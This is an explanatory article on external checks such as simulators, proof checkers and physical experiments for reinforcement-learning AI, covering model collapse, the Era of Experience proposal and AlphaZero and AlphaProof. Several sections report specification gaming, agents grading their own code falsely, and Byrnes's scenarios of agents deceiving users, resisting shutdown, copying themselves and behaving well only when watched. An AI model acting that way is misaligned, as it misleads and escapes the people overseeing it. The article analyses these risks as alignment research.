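# Simulators and physical experiments as a check on AI that learns beyond human data

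## Why learning beyond human data needs an outside check

Most AI systems in wide use start from human records. Developers of a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, fit its billions of numerical parameters to text written mostly by people, then adjust the model using ratings of its answers. Reinforcement learning, an older line of work in AI, doesn't need a record to copy. A program acts by trial and error, receives a numerical score for the results, and changes its behaviour to raise the score. The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed that AI should now learn mainly from this kind of experience.

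When an AI system learns things people don't know, people can't use their own knowledge to correct it. The correction has to come from another source, such as the rules of a game, a simulation or a laboratory instrument. External grounding means feedback from such a source, rather than from the system itself or from people's opinions of its output.

### A robot arm and two bricks

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) describes a simulated robot arm that has to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The program that runs the arm is an agent, meaning a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and receives the results. Every 50 milliseconds, the agent receives a list of numbers: the angles and speeds of the arm's six joints and three fingers, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distance from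 each brick to the point where the fingertips would close. It returns nine numbers, one speed for each joint and finger. The rule that turns the inputs into these speeds is the policy, usually a neural network. The attempt ends after 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The score, or reward, is 1 if one brick sits on the other and 0 if not.

A transition model describes how the world responds to an action. Given the current situation and an action, it assigns a probability to each situation that could come next. On a workbench, physics determines what happens next. Popov and colleagues used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, which is a program that computes the result of an action from written equations.

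The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which the agent tries to maximise the return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The agent's effective horizon, which is roughly how far ahead it looks, is 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, or five seconds for the arm.

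Learning from the final reward alone failed because an arm that moves at random almost never stacks one brick on the other, so it had no successes to learn from. The researchers added smaller rewards along the way, such as 0.125 for getting the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for lifting it, plus graded credit for getting closer. With these, the arm learned the whole task. Under one version of the rewards, however, it learned to flip the brick over instead. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the arm earned reward for the height of the brick's bottom face, which flipping the brick also raises. In *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a simulated arm that should have built towers learned to keep the top two blocks in its gripper, until the designers added a reward for moving the hand away.

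In both cases the simulator correctly computed where the bricks were, but the reward formula counted the wrong thing. A grounded reward is one that a program computes from measured consequences rather than from a person's advance judgement of an action. It guards against false beliefs about what happened, but not against a bad choice of what to measure.

### What happens when a model learns only from itself

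Suppose we draw n numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², fit a new normal distribution to them, draw the next n numbers only from the new one, and repeat. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, sets the new variance to the average squared distance of the n numbers from their own mean. Their average squared distance from the true mean would be σ² in expectation. But the sample mean is calculated from the numbers themselves, so it fits them more closely than the true mean does. The squared distance between the two means is σ²/n on average, and the fitted variance is lower than σ² by exactly this amount in expectation.

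So the expected variance is σ²(1 − 1/n) after one round and σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵏ after k rounds. With n = 100, each round removes one percent of the remaining variance on average. About 37% of the original variance is left after 100 rounds (the same 0.99¹⁰⁰ as above) and about 5% after 300. The variance shrinks even though each curve is the best fit to its data.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate but does not prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the expected variance then stays constant, while the variance in each run still goes to zero. This happens because random changes multiply. A variance that rises by half in one round and falls by half in the next ends at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its starting value. A few runs with very large variances keep the average constant while the variance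 in nearly all the others shrinks. The mean also drifts and settles on a wrong value.

This loss of variety and accuracy over generations is called model collapse. Rare events disappear first, since a finite sample often misses them. In the founding paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved that variety shrinks for bell curves, then tested for the same effect in a small language model, OPT-125m. Training on real Wikipedia text lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts such text, from 115 to 34. Later generations, each trained on the previous one's output, did worse. The decline was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round.

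How quickly this happens is less settled. In bell curves the decay takes roughly n rounds, and n is enormous in practice. For words, the bound of Suresh and colleagues guarantees only about a 10% chance that a word seen once in the original text survives ten rounds, while a word seen 100 times is almost sure to survive. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) nonetheless reports that collapse typically begins after a few generations when fresh data is short. Much of the difference is probably because neural networks add errors from limited expressive power and imperfect training to the sampling error that even a perfect fit would have.

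On the present view, model collapse depends on what happens to the old data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies the case where all of it is kept. Each round adds a batch of samples to the pool, some real and some from the current model, and refits the curve without knowing which is which. The paper proves that the estimates converge on the truth exactly when a sum grows without limit. Each round adds one term to this sum, the fraction of real data in the new batch times the batch's share of the pool. Any fixed fraction of real data above zero is enough, even one percent. With equal batches, a fraction that falls like 1/log t at round t is also enough, but one that falls like 1/√t is not. Convergence slows once generated samples make up more than half of each batch, and it slows without limit as their share approaches one.

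Their mathematics also shows that if a pool keeps its original data, the expected variance never falls by more than a fraction 2/n, where n is the size of the first real sample, so the curve does not narrow to a point. But without fresh data, the estimate of the mean never becomes better than the first sample allowed, so learning anything further takes new information from outside.

### What an outside verifier adds

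That information can also come from a judgement on the model's own output. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. The digits grew sharper when an outside filter discarded bad images, and degenerated without it. The paper also analyses a simple regression problem in which the verifier accepts any data point consistent with its own rough estimate of the answer. In the long run, the model converges on the centre of the verifier's estimate, even if the true answer is elsewhere. The verifier's strictness affects only how fast this happens. A biased verifier can therefore help while the model is less accurate than the verifier, but hold the model back afterwards.

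*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) compared three learning loops on 48 small hidden programs that generate strings of bits. Each loop began with eight known bits and ran for 14 rounds. The loop that accepted its own predictions as new evidence ended with an accuracy of 0.538 on the bits that followed, barely above chance. The loop that received a true bit each round ended at 0.990, and the one that chose which bit to ask for reached 1.000. All three agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so internal consistency could not show which was learning. The comparison favored the loops with an outside source, because that source gave correct answers and a real experiment returns noisy ones. But the result supports the paper's distinction between autonomy and closure. A system that reads instruments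 and submits its conjectures to a proof checker can run without people and remain open to correction.

Language-model agents have the same problem when they write their own tests. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had models write programs that play Atari games and the tests to judge them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave its Pong player a perfect 1.00, but the player actually scored −21, losing every point. The researchers then added a small hidden trial that returned only "accept" or "reject". On the game Breakout, all six models compared produced final programs that scored higher with the trial than without it. GPT-5.5's programs averaged 15.2 with the trial and 7.4 without it. Each average comes from three runs with widely varying scores, so there is better evidence that the trial helped than of how much it helped.

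### Four sources of outside feedback

Exact rules provide the cleanest outside check. Whether a position in Go is legal, or whether a line of a formal proof follows from the lines before it, does not depend on what experts think. A program that applies the rules of Go reproduces the game completely. People still choose the game, the axioms and the statement to prove, and a proof checker will accept a valid proof even if the statement is not the one they meant to prove.

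A simulator such as MuJoCo uses equations that only approximate the world. Once the equations are set, nobody's opinion of a brick-stacking technique affects where the brick lands. Human judgment is involved earlier, when people decide which effects to include and what friction to assume, and again when they write the reward. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021), for example, describes a robot that stacks irregular shapes. In simulation, an object counted as stacked if it lay within 3 centimetres horizontally and 1 centimetre vertically of a target point. A different rule applied on the real robot.

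In a learned world model, a neural network replaces a simulator's equations. The network learns to predict the results of actions from recordings of real events, which is the reason to trust it. But people choose what to record and whose actions to include. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that the most important events, such as dangerous failures, may be missing from the recordings. The method also has two other weaknesses. Small prediction errors grow as the network's outputs become its next inputs (compounding error), and a policy can score well because the network's predictions are wrong (model exploitation).

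Physical measurement needs no model of the world. In *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2023) taught real robot arms to stack irregular shapes without a simulator or human demonstrations. Training took about 400,000 attempts of up to 20 seconds each, or as much as 2,200 robot-hours, not counting resets. Real gravity and friction determined the result of each attempt, but the researchers chose the cameras and sensors and defined success. The red object had to rest on the blue one with the gripper at least 10 centimetres away, so the robot couldn't succeed by never letting go.

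### The fidelity ceiling

Fidelity is how closely a simulator or world model matches the real system in the respects that matter for the task. The fidelity ceiling is the limit on what an agent can learn from the simulator or model, given what it leaves out or gets wrong. This ceiling depends on the task as well as the simulator. For example, a crude model of friction may do no harm when a robot arm only has to reach for an object but cause failure when the arm has to balance one.

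Lampe and colleagues came close to measuring such a ceiling. Earlier teams had left out the wrist's force sensor because its simulated and real readings differed too much for a policy to carry over. Yet one set of shapes sometimes requires the arm to nudge the bottom object onto its side gently, since any force above 20 newtons ends the attempt. On this set, a policy trained on real data succeeded in 43% of attempts with only the sensors a simulator could imitate, and in 78% with force and torque readings added and everything else equal. The final policy averaged 96% across five sets, against 82% for the best earlier method, which had combined simulation with real data. The first comparison is better evidence for a ceiling, because the second mixes differences in algorithm and data. Even the first measures the effect of missing sensor readings, not of faulty physics.

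*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents the simulation lemma, which bounds the gap between a policy's return in a model and its return in reality. If the model's transition probabilities are off by at most ε at each step, and R is the largest reward per step, the gap is at most a constant times εR/(1 − γ)². The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is squared because a longer horizon allows more steps for errors to occur and leaves more future reward for each error to affect. The largest possible return is R/(1 − γ), so with an error of 1% per step and an effective horizon of 100 steps, the bound is about as large as that maximum. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), sharper analysis cannot remove this dependence on horizon and error. However, the bound describes the worst case, and the gap is far smaller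 for many models.

The Shanghai group argues that the diversity of recorded experience limits how well a learned model can perform, and that more computing power only brings it closer to that limit. This is a premise of their article, not an experimental finding, but it fits the result of Yi and colleagues, in which no amount of retraining improved a model beyond the level of its verifier.

### More capable, or shown to be safe

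Outside feedback can make a system better at a task, but that doesn't settle whether it can also show that the system is safe. The flipped brick is a small example of the difference. As Krakovna and colleagues note, a researcher who develops learning algorithms can count such a trick as a success because the agent found a way to raise its reward, but someone who wanted the bricks stacked can't.

The real-robot study counted forced stops separately from successes. On the difficult shapes, force sensing cut the share of attempts that ended at the force limit from 30.2% to 5.6%. A success rate alone would not have shown this, because dropping a block and slamming into it both count as failures. Measuring success and measuring safety also require different amounts of evidence. Each candidate policy was tested in 200 attempts, which is plenty to distinguish a 43% success rate from a 78% one. But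 even with zero accidents in 200 independent attempts, the true accident rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

A check also becomes weaker evidence when it is used to steer training. For this reason, Guo and colleagues kept their final evaluation separate from the hidden trial. When they gave the models the trial's scores, final Breakout results fell for five of the six models, though several of these drops were within the variation between runs. GPT-5.5's result fell from 15.2 to 8.3.

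Real trials are arguably the most independent check, but they are often too dangerous or disruptive to run. A drone cannot crash thousands of times in the open air to learn, as Bista observes, and a network controller cannot overload a live network on purpose. For safety, researchers therefore fall back on simulators and learned models, including for the rare and violent events where recordings are scarcest and the equations have been tested least.

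## The proposal that agents learn from their own experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose that outside feedback should be the main source of an AI system's knowledge. They predict that a new generation of agents will surpass people mainly by learning from the results of their own actions. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, and Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which learned to play board games better than any person. Their essay reports no new experiment, so the case rests on argument and on what earlier systems achieved.

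### The claimed ceiling on human data

Part of Silver and Sutton's argument is that developers have already used most of the data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will, and that progress from imitation alone is slowing. They think a fixed method for generating synthetic data doesn't solve this, because an improving agent soon outgrows what the method can produce. Data from the agent's own actions can keep up. For instance, when a chess program plays against itself, its opponent gets stronger whenever it does.

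More text would also leave some things out of reach, since no archive contains a theorem that nobody has proved.

Human ratings of a model's answers also limit what it can learn. Silver and Sutton call such rating prejudgement, because the rater judges an action without seeing its consequences. If an expert marks down a proposed experiment because it looks odd, the agent learns to stop proposing similar experiments, including any that would have worked.

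The point about ratings follows fairly directly from how such training works. The claim that progress is slowing is empirical, but the essay gives no measurements for it. Silver and Sutton also apply the ceiling only to imitation "in isolation", which leaves open how far a system can get by first imitating people and then learning from results.

### Four changes to how agents learn

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from long streams of experience. A chatbot typically handles a short exchange and carries little over to the next one. A health agent connected to a user's wearable sensors could follow sleep and activity for months, and accept worse results one week to improve results over the year. If the agent plans with an imperfect model, its predictions can become less accurate as it plans further ahead. Under the simulation lemma's worst-case bound, extending the effective horizon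 from 7 daily decisions to 365 while keeping the error per step the same multiplies the possible error in the predicted return by about 2,700.

Besides conversing, the agents would run code, operate a computer through its ordinary graphical interface, point a telescope, or move a robot arm in a laboratory. They would read the results from sensors as well as from text.

The agents' rewards would come from measured consequences. An agent that teaches Spanish could be rewarded based on exam results, and one that works on global warming could be rewarded based on carbon dioxide levels. People can still supply the measurement. A user who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded reward, but an expert who approves the recipe beforehand does not. Silver and Sutton also count a materials simulator's output, such as a computed tensile strength, as grounding. This is a generous use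 of the word because the computed strength is only as accurate as the simulator's equations.

Finally, agents would plan by predicting what their actions do to the world, as well as by reasoning in the way people write. A health agent might use a world model to compare how suggesting a gym or a podcast would affect a user's heart rate and sleep, and keep correcting the model as real results came in. Silver and Sutton's reason is that an agent that learned physics from human thought 300 years ago would have reasoned in Newton's terms, and only experiments could have taken it further.

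### A reward with two levels

An agent that maximises one measured quantity may become very capable, but people can't direct it to do whatever they need. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward that changes with the user's goal.

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to "improve my fitness". A neural network takes in the user's messages and sensor readings and returns a single number, the reward, which might depend on resting heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The agent learns by trial and error which advice raises this number. Now and then the user also reports how satisfied they are, and a second learning process uses these reports to adjust the reward network.

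Let w be the adjustable parameters of the reward network. At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy π(w) with the highest expected return under the reward that w defines. At the upper level, the second process looks for the w whose policy π(w) leaves the user most satisfied.

Suppose the reward starts as hours of sleep plus thousands of steps, with heart rate unchanged. A day with 6 hours of sleep and 15,000 steps scores 21, and a day with 8 hours and 9,000 steps scores 17, so the agent pushes the user to walk more and sleep less. The user reports feeling worn out, so the upper level cuts the weight on steps from 1 to 0.2. The first day now scores 6 + 3 = 9 and the second scores 8 + 1.8 = 9.8, so the agent changes its advice.

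Silver and Sutton expect a little human data to steer a lot of autonomous learning, because sensor readings arrive all day while the user gives an opinion only occasionally. But the user's feedback corrects the system only after the harm has happened. In the example, the user had to be worn out before the weights changed. That delay is tolerable when the harm is tiredness, but less so when it is an injury. Silver and Sutton offer the scheme as one possible approach and don't specify an algorithm or a test.

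### The gap between simulation and reality

Learning from experience is not new. Reinforcement learning agents matched or beat people at backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft II, all tasks with a simulator and a clear reward. Silver and Sutton concede that these agents did not make the leap from simulation, where problems are closed and have one precise reward, to reality, where problems are open-ended and have many rewards that are hard to define. Language models took over because human text covers an enormous range of tasks. According to the essay, the field lost agents' ability to discover knowledge for themselves in this change.

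Silver and Sutton expect the next agents to combine the two strengths, now that AI systems can operate computers and reinforcement learning works on open-ended reasoning. The older successes in games don't establish this forecast, because games are easy to practice and can be scored exactly only by leaving out the rest of the world.

They also acknowledge that the change would increase some risks, because agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to step in, and agents that don't reason in human terms may be harder to understand. But they also see three possible benefits for safety.

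One benefit is that an agent that keeps learning can adjust when its hardware breaks or a pandemic changes society, while a fixed system may go on behaving as before. The agent could also notice that its behaviour distresses people and change course. However, constant learning makes safety testing harder, because the agent's policy may change within days of a test.

Silver and Sutton also say that people can correct a bad reward. They discuss the thought experiment of an AI that turns all of Earth's resources into paperclips because its only goal is to make more of them. They argue that with a two-level reward, signs of human concern would change the goal long before that point. They compare this to how people revise the targets they set for one another when someone games those targets. They add that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, in which the agent pursues exactly what people want.

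The last is that physical experience takes time, which might slow the rate at which AI improves itself. Even if AI designs a drug, for example, trials in patients cannot finish overnight. The argument is sound for drugs and also applies to robotic laboratories, where each experiment takes as long as the chemistry or biology requires. It is weaker for self-improvement, because most AI research consists of writing and running programs. A good simulator weakens it further, since one of the main reasons to build a simulator is to avoid waiting for physical experiments.

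### Built worlds and the big world

How much of a brake remains therefore depends on where agents get their experience, and Silver and Sutton have diverged on this question.

Silver left Google DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that plans to have agents learn inside simulations. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe an agent that learns from its own actions "in a world built to teach it", with no human data. This is stricter than the essay's proposal, which allows an agent to start from human knowledge. Huang and Lin write for Sequoia, a venture capital firm that co-led Ineffable's first funding round. Their main evidence is Silver's success with Go, whose rules are more complete than any we have for medicine or materials.

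The company has ample money to try. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round ever, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Four of the six people who joined as "cofounders" by September had worked with Silver at DeepMind. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

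Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with a former student, Khurram Javed. The two had worked at Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's startup. They explained their objections to human-built simulators in an interview, Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026). They start from the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator.

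The argument for it is that the world contains other agents, and an agent cannot hold a complete model of another that is as complex as itself. Every agent must therefore rely on rough approximations. These can work well in the part of the world the agent is in now, but they won't work everywhere, so the agent has to keep learning as it moves on. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes the idea. Earlier versions put an explicit cap on the agent's capacity. In this one, the agent is part of its environment, which limits it however large it grows.

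Sutton thinks simulators fall short for the same reason. A program written by people describes a small world, which leaves out the wear in a robot's motors and the thoughts of the people the robot deals with. Javed adds that the people who build a simulator have to know what to put in it. To train a drone in simulation to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, engineers would first have to work out what realistic echo data looks like, and the drone could learn only what they had understood.

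Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that several newer self-driving companies train their systems mostly in simulation, then adjust them for real roads, and do well. Javed didn't dispute the result, but asked how many engineers it took. Those engineers presumably built a simulator, saw the car fail in reality, repaired the simulator and repeated this. Javed would have the agent do this itself, by learning a model from its own experience and correcting the model when its predictions fail. So Sutton and Javed want agents to make their own simulators, rather than do without them.

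The hypothesis shows that every simulator has a fidelity ceiling, but not that the ceiling is too low for a particular job. The self-driving example suggests that it is high enough for some jobs. Simulators that agents learn themselves are still vulnerable to compounding error and model exploitation. An agent can also correct its model of a crash only after it has seen something close to one.

The method is also not ready. Javed says that no system has learned a model and planned with it using abstractions it discovered for itself, such as "take a flight to another city" rather than a prediction for the next millisecond. His claim is more defensible than Sutton's broader one in the interview, that AI has no instances of learning a model and then planning with it. Sutton allowed that a counterexample might exist, and MuZero, a DeepMind program that Silver helped to build, is one because it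 learned models of Atari and board games and planned with them.

Oak Lab is starting with a more basic problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that adjusts all its parameters to fit one new example can overwrite what it knew before. Developers of language models mostly avoid this by freezing the parameters once training ends. In the design Sutton presented in his talk *The Oak Architecture*, every component keeps learning, and the system also learns a separate learning speed for each parameter, so most parameters would barely change in response to any single example. The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) reports that in the lab's first tests, a method of this type found the real pattern in noisy data where the standard method failed. The lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns in real time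 on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed calls this impossible with today's memory chips but hopes for it in five to ten years.

### Byrnes's objection

The agents need a reward whichever world they learn in, and the most detailed criticism of the proposal concerns this reward. Steven Byrnes (2025), who works full-time on aligning reinforcement learning agents, agrees in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that powerful future AI will probably consist of such agents. He argues that the two-level reward would not keep them safe.

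He first argues that agents can game measurements. The flipped brick was a smaller example of the same problem. If the fitness reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, an agent can raise it by strapping the tracker to a paint-shaking machine. If the reward counts sleep, it can sedate the user. An agent with enough power could force the user to exercise and stop them from switching it off. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

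Letting the user correct the reward doesn't solve the problem, because the user's satisfaction is also a measurement, which an agent can raise by pressuring or deceiving the user. Silver suggested on a DeepMind podcast that a system could read people's signs of distress and happiness and stop making paperclips when they became upset, though he said he doesn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that such an agent also earns reward by suppressing the signs of distress.

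He pictures the upper level as choosing the weights on 100 different measurements. If every combination of weights rewards some dangerous behaviour, choosing among them more cleverly doesn't help. In the fitness example, lowering the weight on steps from 1 to 0.2 makes cheating less rewarding, but at any weight above zero, a step faked by shaking the tracker is still rewarded as much as a real one.

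Silver and Sutton's answer would be to fix such faults as they appear. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop, in which programmers train the agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. The designers who stopped a simulated arm from clinging to its blocks used this loop successfully. Byrnes expects it to keep working for some time and then fail badly. An agent that is good at planning can foresee that its programmers will switch it off if they dislike what it does, and can plan around that like any other obstacle. It might copy itself to other computers but behave well while people are watching, so the programmers would see nothing to correct. Years of impressive and profitable products would not be evidence against his prediction, because the loop works until agents can plan that well.

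Another difficulty is that an agent plans using a learned estimate of future reward, called the value function, rather than the actual reward. This estimate can be wrong about situations the agent hasn't met. Normally the agent tries the plan, receives the actual reward and updates the estimate, but if the plan was to escape or to rewrite the reward, the update comes too late. As a human parallel, Byrnes notes that many people refuse an addictive drug although their brains would reward them for taking it, and that some recovering addicts take medicines that block the reward. Those choices are admirable, but a programmer who relies on the reward to control an agent would not want the agent to make equivalent ones.

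Byrnes also explains why good behaviour would be poor evidence that an agent is kind. Most people are kind partly because they have innate social drives. A language model behaves much as people do because it learned by imitating their writing. An agent that learns only from measured rewards has neither source of kindness, so if it acts kindly, the most likely reason is that doing so currently increases its reward. If he is right, Ineffable's decision not to use human data would remove a safeguard as well as a limit on what its agents can learn.

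He suspects that a suitable reward exists, perhaps one modelled on human social instincts, but says nobody yet knows how to write it.

The argument about measurements is the best supported, because researchers have documented many small cases. The argument about concealment is a prediction about agents much more capable than those of 2025, and Byrnes supports it with reasoning rather than experiments. That reasoning is enough to show that the two-level scheme lacks a safeguard, but it is weaker support for his claim that such agents would almost certainly be callous underneath.

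### Replies to Byrnes

In the comments, one reader suggested that gaming might hold back capability before it became dangerous. The reader argued that agents that write convincing but false papers, or code that only appears to work, are of little use, so companies would have to solve the problem before they could build anything powerful.

Byrnes answered by proposing a reward button, which a person would press only once the result was proven, for example after a billion dollars of profit had stayed in the bank through a waiting period. This would train a very useful agent, but it would not solve the problem of the agent's motives, and it would work only until the agent could seize the button. The commenter objected that waiting for human verdicts would throw away most of the value of automation. Byrnes disagreed because people need only judge the outcome, just as anyone can tell whether an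 umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

As Silver and Sutton say, grounded rewards correct a hasty judgement because they are assigned after its consequences appear, but this works only where those consequences are easy to see. Byrnes himself excludes alignment research from such cases, because a wrong argument there can convince people for years.

The same commenter pointed out that pure reinforcement learning had its greatest successes in games, where cheating the score was hardly possible. This supports Byrnes's worry more than it answers it, because a fitness tracker doesn't prevent cheating in the same way.

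Another commenter argued that human feedback would deal with the examples. An agent is too weak to coerce anyone while its values are forming, the commenter reasoned, so its attempts at manipulation would get bad ratings and it would learn to avoid them. Byrnes compared this to the idea that a chess program that learns early not to lose its queen will never discover a queen sacrifice. He said that a strong learner keeps exploring and finds the exceptions. He accepted that continual learning corrects most mistaken generalisations, except those involving irreversible actions or situations that the agent avoids exploring.

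A third reader suggested that a defender of Silver might say alignment is an ordinary engineering problem and that there will be time to work on it before agents can do irreparable harm. Byrnes replied that nobody can know the problem has a solution until someone finds one. Much of the disagreement is about whether dangerous agents will give clear warnings while people can still control them. Silver and Sutton's step-by-step correction could work if they do, but not if the first clear sign comes from an agent that can already resist.

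Others put more hope in containment, where people restrict possibly hostile agents, reset their memories and have them do safety research. Byrnes thinks it is a bad plan to rely on containing opponents that keep getting more capable. Resetting memories also fits the proposal poorly, since an agent that learns throughout its life would lose what it had learned.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025. In an earlier talk, Sutton had asked whether the threat is a property of AIs that don't exist yet or something people project onto them. Byrnes responded that the essay itself makes confident predictions about AIs that don't exist yet. Byrnes has not softened his position since. In December 2025 he called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions, and in February 2026 he wrote a post titled *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence).

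### Language models that already learn from results

Human data and experience may be less opposed than the dispute suggests. A developer can train a language model on human text and then use reinforcement learning to reward it for results that a program can check. The essay gives the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. A system like this begins with human knowledge but relies on the checker, not that knowledge, to determine which of its new proofs are valid.

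In June 2026, Sutton argued that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own output (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*). The 2026 experiments by Guo and colleagues support his claim about evaluation but count against his conclusion about discovery. Models that judged their own game-playing programs badly wrote better ones when a hidden outside trial evaluated the programs instead. In mathematics, a proof checker can provide this outside evaluation.

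Sutton granted part of this in the Sequoia interview. He said that AI "can do the math things" because the rules are known, as they are in Go. He doubts that the same approach will work where an agent has to discover the rules. Mathematics provides little evidence about that narrower claim, so the useful evidence has to come from laboratories and robots.

He also objects that a language model's parameters never change once people are using it. Huang mentioned an exception, the code-completion model of the software company Cursor. Javed agreed that Cursor updates its models on data from users, but complained that it pools the experience of thousands of people into each update, so nobody can teach their own copy something specific. That is a difference in efficiency and degree, much smaller than the difference between a model that never changes and one that learns.

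The mixed approach doesn't avoid Byrnes's objection either. In 2025 he still treated a language model's friendliness as some evidence of good intentions, because most of its behaviour came from human writing. But he also saw a small but growing amount of ruthless behaviour in models trained more heavily on results. On his account, as more of a model's ability comes from reward, its origins in human writing become a weaker guide to what it will do.

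## Go and formal mathematics, where the simulator is exact

Sutton accepts that AI can learn Go and mathematics because people already know the rules. The rules make up the whole subject, so a game inside a correct Go program is a real game, and a proof that a correct checker accepts is a real proof. An agent that trains on either faces no sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy moves from a simulator to the real system. This helps explain why Silver and Sutton take some of their best evidence from these two areas.

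### How AlphaZero learns

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a neural network that takes in a position and returns a probability p(a) for each possible move a, along with a number v between −1 and 1 that predicts the result. The network's parameters, θ, start at random values, so its first predictions are worthless.

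Before each move, the program explores many continuations using Monte Carlo tree search. The search favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability, moves that have led to positions with a high v, and moves that it has rarely tried. Each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability, π(a), and the program draws its move from these probabilities. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

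Training adjusts θ to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the predicted result approaches the real one, and the second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those from the search. The last term, weighted by a small constant c, keeps the parameters from growing too large.

Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 10%, but 60% of the search's visits go to that move because the positions that follow look good. Training moves the network's probability towards 60%. The next search then starts from better predictions and produces better training targets. The only outside information in this loop is which moves are legal and who won.

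AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 64 to train the network. In a 100-game match after training, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

### How AlphaProof learns

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, introduced it in 2013. A user works on a proof by entering commands called tactics, such as one that starts a proof by induction, and Lean updates the list of what remains to be proved. In his talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) compares this process to playing a game, and DeepMind's AlphaProof also treats proving as a game.

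In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a network with 3 billion parameters reads the current goals, proposes tactics and estimates how far away a proof is. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean and follows the promising ones. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts that need two and five more tactics, the agent has to prove both, but only the longer part counts, so the score from there is −5 rather than −7.

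Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a prover needs a supply of statements to work on. The researchers had a language model translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones. The system then assigned the agent at random to prove or disprove each statement. The agent could practise on a bad translation even if it no longer matched the original problem. The network learned from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted.

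AlphaProof also started with extensive training on human work. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics, then imitated 300,000 individual steps from human proofs in Lean's shared library, Mathlib. Silver and Sutton cite the growth from 100,000 human proofs to 100 million generated ones, but this probably overstates the growth in variety, since the formal dataset held about 80 versions of each original problem on average.

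Lean and the million human problems reduced the risk of model collapse from training on self-made proofs. Lean rejected every invalid proof, and the human problems kept the subject matter broad. Lean also doesn't pull the model towards a rough estimate of the truth, unlike the biased verifier that Yi and colleagues analysed.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated simpler or more general variants and trained on them before trying again. This raised its success rate on two sets of competition problems by 15 percentage points compared with a long search alone. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached a silver medallist's score, although it needed days of computation. Its main training phase had used about 80,000 chip-days.

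### Mathematics in late 2026

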